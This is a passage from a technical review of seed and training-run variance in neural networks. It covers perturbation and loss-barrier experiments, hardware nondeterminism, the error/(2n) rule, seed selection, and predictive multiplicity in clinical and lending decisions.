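Larger experiments show that the variances from individual sources don't sum to the total variance. Summers and Dinneen used 100 runs for each estimate, and their four single-source variances sum to 3.2 times the variance with every source active. Jordan trained 4,000 CIFAR-10 networks per condition for 64 epochs. Varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when everything varied, and Jordan concluded that any single source was enough to produce the full variance. Bouthillier and colleagues also warn that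 adding the single-source variances doesn't give the total.

Training length affects the result. When Jordan cut training to 4 epochs, fixing the data order and augmentation did reduce the variance, by 26%. In a short run, a small disturbance may not have had time to grow fully, so larger disturbances still cause more variance. Differences in training length could partly explain why some studies find a ranking and others don't, though their networks, settings and measurements also differ.

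Pie charts of "variance by source" are therefore misleading. An experiment that varies one source at a time shows how much spread remains when all the others are fixed. To learn how much fixing one source would reduce the spread, a developer has to fix that source, let the others vary and compare the remaining spread with the full spread.

Studies that only need the total spread should vary every source together. Runs that share a fixed choice, such as one data order, tend to deviate from the overall average in the same direction. Bouthillier and colleagues write the variance of an average over $k$ such runs as

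$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

where $V$ is the variance of one run and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs. More runs shrink the first term but not the second. With $\rho=0.5$, an average over 100 runs is hardly more precise than an average over two independent ones. In their tests, which counted data splits and the search for good settings as sources too, averaging up to 100 runs that varied only the starting weights was at best equivalent to about two fully independent trials.

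### Changing one bit of one weight

Summers and Dinneen searched for the smallest change that would produce the usual amount of variation. They made a one-bit change to a single first-layer weight, moving it to the next number the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracy of two runs then differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second, and more than 10 after the third.

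The result from a single pair of runs could have been a fluke, so Summers and Dinneen repeated the change in 100 runs, picking a random weight each time. They then did the same with other networks and datasets. The table gives the average share of test predictions on which two models disagreed.

| Network and data | All sources varied | One bit changed |
|---|---|---|
| 6-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.1% | 19.8% |
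| 14-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 18-layer network, ImageNet | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| Small language model, newspaper text | 17.4% | 17.7% |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.56% | 0.30% |

In all but the last row, changing one bit had about the same effect as redrawing every random choice. This explains why different sources gave similar results. Any source that changes the weights at all causes at least as much variation as the one-bit change. Redrawing all the starting weights can add little to that, because training already spreads models that start one bit apart about as far apart as they will get.

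The handwritten-digit network is an exception, because changing one bit produced only about half of the usual disagreement. In a network like that, the size of the initial disturbance still matters, so ranking the sources of randomness can make sense.

In linear models, which have no hidden layers, Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change altered no predictions and that training stayed close to its original path. These models have a convex loss, so training reaches the minimum from any start. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.28 points for a fully connected layer and 0.14 for a convolutional one. The sensitivity therefore comes from training networks with hidden layers, rather than from any one random choice.

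### Perturbing a run partway through

The one-bit experiment disturbs training only at the start. Kwok and colleagues ran a five-step experiment to find out how sensitive a run is at later points, and whether the sensitivity comes from the network itself or from the random batches that follow.

1. Choose the starting weights, either random or from an already trained network.
2. Train the network to step $t$, giving weights $w_t$.
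3. Copy the network and add a small perturbation to one copy, giving $w_t' = w_t+\sigma\varepsilon$.
4. Train both copies to the end with identical batches, augmentation and deterministic arithmetic.
5. Measure how different the two final networks are.

The perturbation has direction $\varepsilon$ and size $\sigma$, scaled so that $\sigma=1$ matches the size of a random initialization. The direction was either the gradient of a randomly drawn batch, as if the copy had taken one extra training step, or random noise on every weight. Without a perturbation, the two copies ended up identical, so any difference at the end must come from step 3.

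Their main measure was the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss on the straight line between the two networks' weights. For final weights $w$ and $w'$ and a training loss $\ell$,

$$B(w,w')=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha w+(1-\alpha)w'\big)-\alpha\,\ell(w)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(w')\Big]$$

At $\alpha=0.5$, every weight is the average of its values in the two networks. If the two networks each have a loss of 0.1 and the averaged network has a loss of 2.1, the barrier is at least 2.0. A barrier near zero means the networks lie in the same valley, or basin, of the loss. Kwok and colleagues evaluated the loss at 11 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$.

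In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, a perturbation at the start produced a large barrier even when it was only 0.01% of the size of the initial weights. Perturbing a single weight was enough. The same perturbations had much less effect about 125 steps in, or 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only perturbations as large as about 10% of the size of the initial weights still produced a barrier.

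Perturbations at the start of training caused high barriers whether they were random noise or an extra gradient step, although the networks tolerated random noise somewhat better. Later in training, the direction of the perturbation mattered more. A network that is stable against one kind of perturbation may therefore still be sensitive to another.

Changes to the training recipe reduced the sensitivity but didn't remove it. Extending warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value) from 2% to 20% of training lowered the barriers, as did replacing the 20-layer network with a wider 8-layer one that had a similar number of weights. Combining the two changes helped more than either alone, but a perturbation at the start still produced a barrier. Training was less stable with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, than with plain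 stochastic gradient descent. The effects of batch size and weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) are unclear because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on both.

Networks that started from pre-trained weights were usually far more stable. When Kwok and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 and then on CIFAR-10, perturbations of up to 1% of the initialization's size caused almost no barrier. Transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 was slightly less stable. More pre-training didn't always help. For the language model BERT, the longest-trained of three starting checkpoints gave the largest barriers on two tasks. A language model with a billion weights showed a similar pattern when trained further on mathematics problems.

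### Why the growth is not exponential

The name "butterfly effect" comes from the theory of chaos, where small differences grow exponentially. A linear approximation suggests that neural networks could behave this way. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the two copies' weights at step $t$. Both take a step with the same batch, so to a first approximation

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$$

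where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures its curvature. In a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the difference by $1-\eta_t h$. The difference shrinks if $h$ is between 0 and $2/\eta_t$. It grows if $h$ is negative, as on a ridge, or larger than $2/\eta_t$, as in a very narrow valley where each step overshoots the bottom. Growth of just 1% per step would multiply a difference by about 21,000 in 1,000 steps.

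Kwok and colleagues tracked the barrier and the distance between the copies during training and found that neither grew exponentially. The growth curves were also almost the same for perturbations of very different sizes. Under the linear approximation, a perturbation 100 times larger should keep the copies 100 times farther apart, so the approximation must fail early on. Kwok and colleagues do not settle what determines the actual growth rate.

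Two networks can have weights that are far apart and still behave identically, because reordering the units of a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. Kwok and colleagues searched for a reordering that would align the two copies, but this did not lower the barriers. A better search might have found one that did, but the copies' internal activations also differed, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

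### When a run's outcome is settled

Low barriers between copies that separate late in training suggest that part of the outcome is already decided by then. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) test this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They train a network to step $k$, copy it, and finish training the two copies with different data orders and augmentation. The final networks are linearly connected if the error along the straight line between them rises less than 2 percentage points above the average of the two ends. In that case, the data order after step $k$ no longer affects which valley the run ends in.

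Unlike in the spawn-and-perturb experiment, the copies receive different random choices at every step after $k$, as they would in ordinary training. Kwok and colleagues found that this continuing noise produces barriers at least as large as those from a single perturbation.

Of the networks Frankle and colleagues tried, only the smallest, trained on handwritten digits, passed the test from the first step. For the others, error midway between the two final networks rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies started from the same weights. Data order and augmentation alone can therefore send runs into separate valleys. This is another reason not to take the separate solutions Fort and colleagues found as evidence that starting weights matter more than data order.

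The larger networks passed the test when the copies separated later:

| Network and data | Point at which the runs became linearly connected |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that separate later have fewer steps left to drift apart, so the result could have been a side effect of shorter training. Frankle and colleagues checked this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by training every pair of copies for the full length after the split, and the results were indistinguishable from the original ones.

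Runs that have settled into the same valley can still end up with different predictions. Summers and Dinneen trained models identically for a number of epochs and then let one source of randomness vary, with 100 models for each starting point. When the randomness began after 50 of the 500 epochs, the spread in accuracy was nearly as high as when it was there from the start, and it fell only gradually as the randomness started later. Their network had 14 layers and a different training recipe, so the 10% point in their runs doesn't correspond exactly to the 3% point for ResNet-20, but it is well beyond the stage at which that similar network had settled into one valley.

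The two results are compatible because a barrier is computed from an average over many examples. Two networks in the same valley can have a low average loss all along the line between them and still give different answers on particular inputs. The average can also be low when the barrier is high on a few hard examples. Researchers who use linear connectivity to decide when a run is settled should therefore also measure the spread of predictions on their query inputs.

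### Variation that remains with every seed fixed

Training several models with all seeds the same measures hardware noise. In an experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, such runs had no churn on a CPU and 3.7% on a GPU. The weights diverged within 100 steps on the GPU but were still identical after 10,000 steps on the CPU. The CPU result confirmed that the researchers had fixed all the other sources of randomness.

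Small errors are enough to make training runs diverge. Summers and Dinneen found that non-deterministic arithmetic changed the output of one operation by 0.003%, and Kwok and colleagues report that their single-weight perturbation was well below hardware noise. If a perturbation that small makes a network's runs diverge, ordinary GPU arithmetic will too.

Coakley and Gundersen cite experiments by Pham and colleagues in which implementation factors alone, such as parallel arithmetic, changed accuracy by up to 2.9% overall and up to 52.4% on a single class. These are the most extreme cases Pham and colleagues found, so they are weak evidence of how much a typical pair of runs differs.

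Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained image classifiers on GPUs and found a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different seeds. They conclude that the GPU is the dominant source of randomness because the first figure is 74% of the second, though the GPU's share of the variance is only about 55%. Neither percentage measures how much variation the seeds would cause on deterministic hardware, because the sources interact. By the same reasoning, both arithmetic, at 85% of the full standard deviation, and starting weights, at 88%, would be dominant in the Summers and Dinneen experiment.

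Hardware noise also complicates the one-source experiments, because on a GPU with ordinary settings, an experiment meant to vary only the data order also varies the arithmetic. It is sensible to start by doing a few runs with every seed fixed to check whether this is happening. If those runs already show most of the full spread, fixing the data order or the starting weights will reduce it little until the arithmetic is deterministic too. Follow-up work that Coakley and Gundersen summarize similarly found that removing randomness from one component of the hardware and software doesn't effectively reduce the overall variability.

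### Seed noise against resampled data

All these experiments hold the training data fixed. To study data removal, we also need to know how large seed noise is compared with the effect of changing the data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) compares the two on individual test inputs.

They trained $B$ models on the full dataset with different seeds. They then made $B$ versions of the dataset by giving every training example a random weight, and trained $B$ models on each version. With $B=10$, this takes 110 models in total. The random weights imitate drawing a new sample of data but keep every example, while the usual bootstrap leaves many out.

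For one test input, let $p_{D,s}$ be the class probabilities from dataset $D$ and seed $s$. Let $\bar p_D$ be their average over seeds, and $\bar p$ their average over both datasets and seeds. The total spread then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{D,s}\,\|\,\bar p)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{D,s}\,\|\,\bar p_D)}_{\text{seeds}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p_D\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{resampling}}$$

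The seed part measures how far single runs are from the average for their own dataset, and the resampling part measures how much those averages vary between datasets. This split is the same as the one between run-to-run and sampling variance, except that it uses KL divergence instead of squared differences. Jain and Bates write the same quantities in terms of entropy and mutual information.

They fitted a line through the origin to the two parts across all test inputs. Its slope gives the typical ratio of the resampling part to the seed part.

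| Data | Training | Models per dataset | Resampling relative to seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | From scratch | 10 | 0.21 |
| AG News (news articles) | Fine-tuned language model | 10 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | From scratch | 4 | 0.50 |
| ISIC (skin lesions, 900 training images) | New layers on a pre-trained network | 10 | 0.55 |

Seed noise was larger on all four datasets, including the one with only 900 training images. The ratios may overstate the effect of the data, because an average over $B$ seeds still contains some seed noise, which makes the dataset averages appear to vary more than they do. If the ratio were calculated from variances, with fresh seeds for each dataset, this noise would add about $1/B$ to it. That would be about 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.25 for ImageNet, or half of each measured value.

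Bouthillier and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their experiments, resampling the data caused more variance than any other source, and starting weights generally caused less than half as much. But they drew a new training set each time and tested each model on the examples left out of it, so the test set changed too, whereas Jain and Bates kept the test inputs the same. A simple formula for the error of an accuracy score on a finite test set reproduced most of the variation Bouthillier and colleagues saw, so much of their "data" variance probably comes from changing the test examples.

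The comparison by Jain and Bates suggests that in removal experiments with only one run per dataset, seed noise will often hide the effect of a moderate change in the data. Seed noise on the full dataset was between 83% and 94% of its size on the reweighted ones, so random reweighting seems to have made the models slightly less repeatable, possibly because uneven weights leave fewer examples with much influence on training. The inputs with the most seed noise were largely the same on the full and reweighted datasets, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. Random changes to the data therefore left the pattern of unstable inputs mostly intact, and a removal method would have to choose its examples deliberately to make those inputs much more stable.

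## Deciding whether the spread matters

A developer about to release a model may want to know whether another training run would have produced a better one. A patient whose X-ray is read by the model cares more about whether another run would have given a different diagnosis. The answer can be no for the developer and yes for the patient, because well-trained image classifiers from different runs are often almost equally good but still disagree about many individual images.

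### Lucky seeds

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, for about 30 seconds each. The worst seed reached 89.01% accuracy and the best 90.83%. Computer-vision researchers would usually accept a gap that large as a real improvement if it came from a new method. Picard also trained the network with 500 seeds for twice as long. The spread stopped shrinking once accuracy levelled off, and Picard took this to mean that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

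However, a run can score better without producing a better model. Any test set contains borderline images, and a run that happens to get most of them right will score well even if it would do no better than other runs on new images. Test-set variance, the variance across runs of accuracy on one finite test set, includes this luck. Population-level variance measures real differences in quality because it is the variance across runs of accuracy on the whole distribution the test images came from.

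Jordan separated the two in a 2023 study, later revised, by training 60,000 nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10 for each of four durations. One duration was zero epochs, so those networks were untrained and guessed at random.

| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

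Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves and scored every network on both. If some runs produce better models, the networks that do well on one half should also do well on the other. They did after short training, but after 64 epochs the correlation had almost disappeared. The best quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half wasn't above average on the second.

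### Independent errors

Jordan explains this result with a simple model of how errors arise. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get test image $i$ wrong. Errors are independent if a mistake on one image gives no information about whether the same run will make a mistake on another. A run's error rate then behaves like the average of $n$ tosses of differently biased coins, with variance

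$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

Of the two test images from the first section, 36.2% of runs labelled one correctly and 60.7% the other. If errors on them are independent, $0.362 \times 0.607 = 21.97\%$ of runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the prediction from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

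For 64-epoch training, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. For 4-epoch training, it predicts 0.22, far below the measured 0.56. After short training, mistakes tend to occur together because some runs do worse on all kinds of images.

The excess over the formula's prediction therefore gives an estimate of the population-level variance:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{pop}}=\frac{n}{n-1}\left[\operatorname{Var}(\text{test error})-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right]$$

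This works because the variance of the test error can be written as a sum over all pairs of images. The $n$ pairs that match an image with itself contribute the coin-toss variance, and subtracting it leaves the covariances between different images. The average covariance between two randomly drawn images equals the population-level variance. The factor $n/(n-1)$ corrects for the missing self-pairs. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over random test sets is the true value.

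For 64 epochs, $0.149^2-0.145^2\approx 0.0012$, whose square root is 0.034. Jordan gets 0.033 points from unrounded figures. The population-level variance is about 20 times smaller than the test-set variance. Two such runs would typically differ in true accuracy by about 0.05 points, or five images in 10,000. The estimate for 4 epochs is 0.52 points, so those runs do differ in quality.

Few studies have enough runs to confirm a difference as small as 0.033 points. At 64 epochs, the excess is about 5% of the test-set variance. Detecting it at two standard errors requires a relative error of 2.5% in the variance, which takes about 3,200 runs. With 50 runs, the relative error is 20%, so only an excess of about 40% or more would be detectable, and the estimated excess can easily be negative.

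### The error/(2n) rule

With two classes and under two assumptions, the error rate alone determines the test-set variance. In the cats-and-dogs example, let $q$ be the share of runs that label a given photograph "cat".

1. Whichever label is right, the share of runs that get the photograph wrong is either $q$ or $1-q$. Its coin-toss variance is $q(1-q)$ in both cases.
2. If errors are independent, the test-set variance is the average of $q(1-q)$ over photographs, divided by $n$.
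3. Two runs disagree on a photograph with probability $2q(1-q)$. The average of $q(1-q)$ is therefore half the churn, and the test-set variance is churn$/(2n)$.
4. Now assume class-wise calibration: among the photographs that a share $q$ of runs label "cat", a share $q$ really are cats. A run is wrong if it answers "cat" for a dog, with probability $q(1-q)$, or "dog" for a cat, with probability $(1-q)q$. The total is $2q(1-q)$, so the error rate equals the churn.

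Together these steps give

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{test accuracy})\approx\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

With a 5% error rate and 10,000 test examples, the variance is $0.05/20{,}000=2.5\times10^{-6}$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. With 1,000 test examples, the standard deviation would be 0.5 points. If the runs also differ in quality, this increases the total variance by almost the full population-level variance.

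Jordan checked the rule on all 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it predicted the measured spread closely ($R^2 = 0.996$). For $k$ classes, Jordan proves only a lower bound on the variance, the error rate divided by $kn$, but the two-class rule is still a useful rough guide. Picard's 10,000 seeds had an average error of about 10%. With 10,000 test images, the rule predicts a spread of 0.22 points, and Picard measured 0.23. Luck on the test images could therefore account for most of the spread that seemed to show that some seeds were better than others.

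The calibration assumption comes from *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), which proves that expected churn equals expected error when the assumption holds. A wide gap between churn and error, as in the ImageNet runs of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, therefore means that calibration has failed and the rule is unreliable. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, add that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, and that checking it on a new dataset requires labels. The churn$/(2n)$ version in step 3 needs neither calibration nor labels, so it is safer for two classes.

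Making runs agree more can also worsen their calibration. If a change to training lowers churn but leaves the error rate the same, the two can no longer be equal, as they are for calibrated runs, and the runs will agree on wrong answers more often than calibrated runs would. In Jordan's follow-up, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), averaging each network's predictions over several altered copies of a test image cut the standard deviation of test accuracy from 0.157 to 0.128 points and raised accuracy from 93.25% to 94.01%, but a measure of calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.053.

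The main finding held in the same follow-up, which used 10,000 runs for each of six recipes. Estimated population-level standard deviations were between 0.018 and 0.037 points, even though no recipe used more than 20 epochs. These deviations seem to depend on how close training is to convergence rather than on the number of epochs. The spread also depends on more than the error rate. Two of Jordan's earlier CIFAR-10 recipes, one with less data and one without augmentation, had equal average accuracy, but their variances differed by a factor of 3.5.

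### When runs do differ in quality

Jordan found two exceptions: unstable fine-tuning, and test data that differ from the training data. For the first, Jordan trained two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. For the second, Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers and tested them on several image collections.

| Model and test data | Estimated population-level standard deviation (points) |
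|---|---|
| BERT-Base, sentence pairs | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, sentence pairs | 2.08 |
| ImageNet classifier, standard validation images | 0.034 |
| Same classifier, ImageNet-V2 (a new sample meant to match the original) | 0.071 |
| Same classifier, ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| Same classifier, ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| Same classifier, ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

BERT-Large has about 100 times the population-level variance of BERT-Base, and its test accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs. Milder instability is easier to overlook. When Jordan raised the CIFAR-10 network's learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0, the estimated population-level variance rose fivefold, but the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points.

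The last three image collections were designed to differ from the training images, and runs vary more on them than on the standard ones. But a run that does better on one of them isn't necessarily better at unfamiliar images in general. Across runs, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet. It was weakly related ($R^2=0.14$) to accuracy on ImageNet-R, probably because both contain many sketches. Jordan leaves open why runs vary more on unfamiliar images.

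*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) found a much larger effect in an earlier language experiment, which fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary examples, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

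Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the exception for unfamiliar data. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, published in 2026, trained an eye-disease model with four seeds. The model's agreement with human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was $0.882\pm0.009$ on images from the original source and $0.410\pm0.057$ on images from another. On the second source, it detected between 16% and 35% of patients needing referral, depending on the seed. Four seeds are too few to estimate the spread precisely, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference in the spread of agreement scores.

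*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) reports a median standard deviation across seeds of 2.25 points on one unfamiliar image collection and 1.17 on another. These figures include chance variation on the test images, but the spread was still large enough to affect conclusions. When an experimental rule for choosing settings disagreed with the standard rule, the better choice depended on the training seed in 10 of 12 cases.

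The medical study *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* fits the same pattern, although its main conclusion is that runs are equally good. Its main test checked whether the confidence intervals for two models' accuracies overlapped, and found that only two of 1,000 models differed from the best in their group. That test is conservative and ignores the fact that both models were tested on the same images. McNemar's test uses this fact by counting the images that only one of the two models gets right.

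For retinal scans, 0–16% of the other runs differed significantly from a reference model on validation images under McNemar's test, depending on the architecture, but 37–59% did on test images. Greater statistical power probably doesn't explain the increase, because the test set was smaller. The best models' error was about 2% on the validation images and 6–12% on the test images, which suggests that the two sets came from different distributions. For blood cells, where error was about the same on both sets, at most 4% of runs differed significantly from the reference on the test set.

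Accuracy is also only one measure of quality. Dufour and colleagues found that retraining an image generator changed its quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same model. Some runs really were better by that score, but tuning a setting called guidance separately for each run halved the spread and changed which runs scored best.

### Choosing the best seed on a validation set

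Researchers often train a model with several seeds and keep the one with the best validation score. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, defends this practice, arguing that the seed should be tuned like any other setting, such as the learning rate. On this view, a researcher who uses a single fixed seed may underestimate how well an architecture can perform. Of the 85 language-processing papers Bethard reviewed, 24 used a single fixed seed.

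The analogy with the learning rate holds only if a good seed's advantage carries over to new data. Suppose validation scores have standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{val}}$ across runs, and true accuracies have standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{pop}}$. If both are roughly normal, a share $\sigma_{\text{pop}}^2/\sigma_{\text{val}}^2$ of any lead on the validation set is real, and the rest is luck. The best of ten runs leads the average by about $1.54\,\sigma_{\text{val}}$, so the expected real gain is

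$$1.54\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{pop}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{val}}}$$

The table applies this formula to Jordan's estimates, with the luck rescaled to the size of each validation set.

| Training | Validation examples | Apparent lead of the best of ten (points) | Expected real gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, 64 epochs | 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| BERT-Base | 407 | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| BERT-Large | 407 | 4.1 | 2.5 |

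The BERT-Large figure is the roughest because failed runs make its distribution lopsided. Jordan's data are consistent with the small gain for BERT-Base. The best 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09 points above average on the test set. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues reported large improvements from re-running BERT fine-tuning and keeping the best result, which Bethard cites in support of tuning the seed. Jordan's estimates support that advice for BERT-Large but imply that the apparent gains for BERT-Base would be almost entirely luck.

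Newer results also show small gains from choosing among seeds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training small classifiers on a language model's internal activations, with 100 seeds for each design. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss, instead of the median seed, lowered test loss by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003. The best seed on the test set was often much better than the chosen one, but nobody could have identified it without the test data, and part of its advantage was probably luck.

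Reporting the best seed's score on the same data used to choose it is misleading, because the score includes the luck that helped that seed get chosen. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the resulting inflation on 1,965 datasets using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For random forests, choosing the best of five seeds inflated AUC by 0.012, and choosing the best of 100 inflated it by 0.026. Logistic regression, which has a convex loss, showed no inflation.

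Selecting a run by its validation score works when real differences between runs are large compared with the noise in that score, and when the validation data resemble the data the model will be used on. A developer can check the first condition by splitting the validation set in half and correlating the runs' scores on the two halves, as Jordan did. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* applied this check to ten networks per dataset, with 50 inputs in each half. On handwritten digits the correlation was at least 0.97, so seeds that were more robust on one half were also more robust on the other. On photographs of Mars it fell as low as 0.31, which is too low to distinguish from zero with only ten networks. The paper advises against picking seeds in either case, but its digit results suggest that selection would work for new digits of the same kind.

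### Stable accuracy with unstable predictions

Even when no run is better than another, the choice of run can affect what happens to a particular person. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) measured this for chest X-rays in *Individual predictions matter*. They trained 50 reproductions of CheXNet, a network that detects 14 findings such as pneumonia. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights and used the same 78,468 training images, so only the order of the data differed.

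Overall performance on the 22,433 test X-rays varied little between runs. For every finding except hernia, which is very rare, the middle 95% of runs covered an AUC range of 0.023 or less. There were 14 findings in all. But the predicted risks for individual X-rays varied widely. Zech and colleagues ranked each predicted risk against all the predictions for that finding, and an X-ray's highest and lowest ranks over the 50 runs were 43 percentile points apart on average. One patient's pneumonia risk ranged from the 48th percentile to the 95th.

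AUC can stay stable because it averages over many pairs of X-rays. If one run ranks one patient with pneumonia lower than usual and another higher, the two changes cancel. The same happens with predicted labels in Jordan's classifiers. After 128 epochs, two networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of test images, or about 520 in 10,000, but the estimate for 64 epochs implies that their true accuracies differ by only about five images in 10,000.

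The 43-point figure is a range over 50 runs, and a range grows with the number of runs. For a normal distribution, the range of 50 draws is about 4.5 standard deviations, so a typical run may be only about 10 percentile points from an X-ray's average. Many of the predicted probabilities were also tiny. The average risk of pneumonia was 1.2%, with a standard deviation across runs of 0.4 percentage points, and a shift of that size can change a patient's rank without changing the treatment.

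Whether a decision changes between training runs depends on how close the prediction is to the threshold for acting on it. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) examined this in simulated patients and a clinical dataset, including runs that differed only in seed. Decisions changed mostly near clinical thresholds, and predictions varied more for neural networks than for logistic regression. Researchers should therefore report how often the decision changes as well as how far the predicted probability moves.

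### Equally accurate models and unequal treatment

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with about the same overall accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same person. Following earlier work, Watson-Daniels and colleagues define it over the set of models whose performance is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of a baseline. This set can be much larger than the distribution over runs, because it includes models that ordinary training would rarely or never produce. Searching it for any conflicting model therefore measures the worst case, while varying seeds measures how much predictions change when the model is retrained.

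Changing only the random seed can make models disagree on many cases. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* compares 1,500 models that, within each task and architecture, differed only in the starting weights of their last layer. At least two of 50 models disagreed on between 1.2% and 50% of test cases, depending on the task and architecture. The highest figure came from breast ultrasound, which had only 546 training images. A larger network made predictions on that task more stable, but it was also more accurate. Where a larger network didn't improve accuracy, stability hardly changed. Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, since all 50 models made the same mistake on some cases.

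Critics argue that decisions based on a single training run are hard to justify. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Black, Raghavan and Barocas's phrase "crisis of justifiability" for cases such as one model refusing a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. The applicant can reasonably ask why the lender used that model, and a random choice of seed is a poor reason. Zech and colleagues compare the situation in medicine to leaving a patient's care to a coin flip.

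The opposing argument, that the spread is harmless, starts from calibration. Jordan's *Calibrated Chaos* (2023) called variance between runs "harmless and inevitable" in its subtitle. Among photographs that 36% of runs label "cat", for example, about 36% are cats, so the disagreement reflects real uncertainty about the answer. Switching to another run would trade one set of mistakes for another of about the same size. By 2024 Jordan had retitled the paper *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, dropping the word "harmless". The original claim is well supported for average accuracy on familiar data, but one run can still give a person the wrong answer when most others would have given the right one.

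Other defences don't depend on calibration. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the number of near-equal models is a poor guide to how much they conflict, because their predictions may largely overlap. It recommends estimating self-consistency, Cooper and colleagues' measure of how often models agree on a person, and comparing the estimate with the worst-case guarantee. The philosophers Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't wrong in itself unless the person has a separate right to a non-arbitrary one. Multiplicity can also help people, since one lender's model may accept an applicant whom another's rejects. Human judgement is inconsistent too. Zech and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists disagreed with their own earlier readings of abdominal scans 25% of the time.

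These defences are strongest when people have several chances or the stakes are low, and weaker for a patient who gets one diagnosis from one model, particularly if a few extra runs would have shown that the case was borderline. A hospital could then send the case to a doctor or average several models. Averaging cut the relative spread by nearly 70% in the X-ray study. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) proposes that developers report conflict ratios, which measure how much models disagree on each case. Organizations using a system under the EU's AI Act could then judge whether its output for a particular person is reliable enough to act on.

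## Spread across runs in language models

Measuring run-to-run variance takes dozens of runs, and few organizations can afford that many for a large language model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites a group that trained ten models with 7 billion weights each, using about 15,000 GPU-hours per model. Most researchers therefore study smaller models or repeat only the later stages of training, often with three to five seeds.

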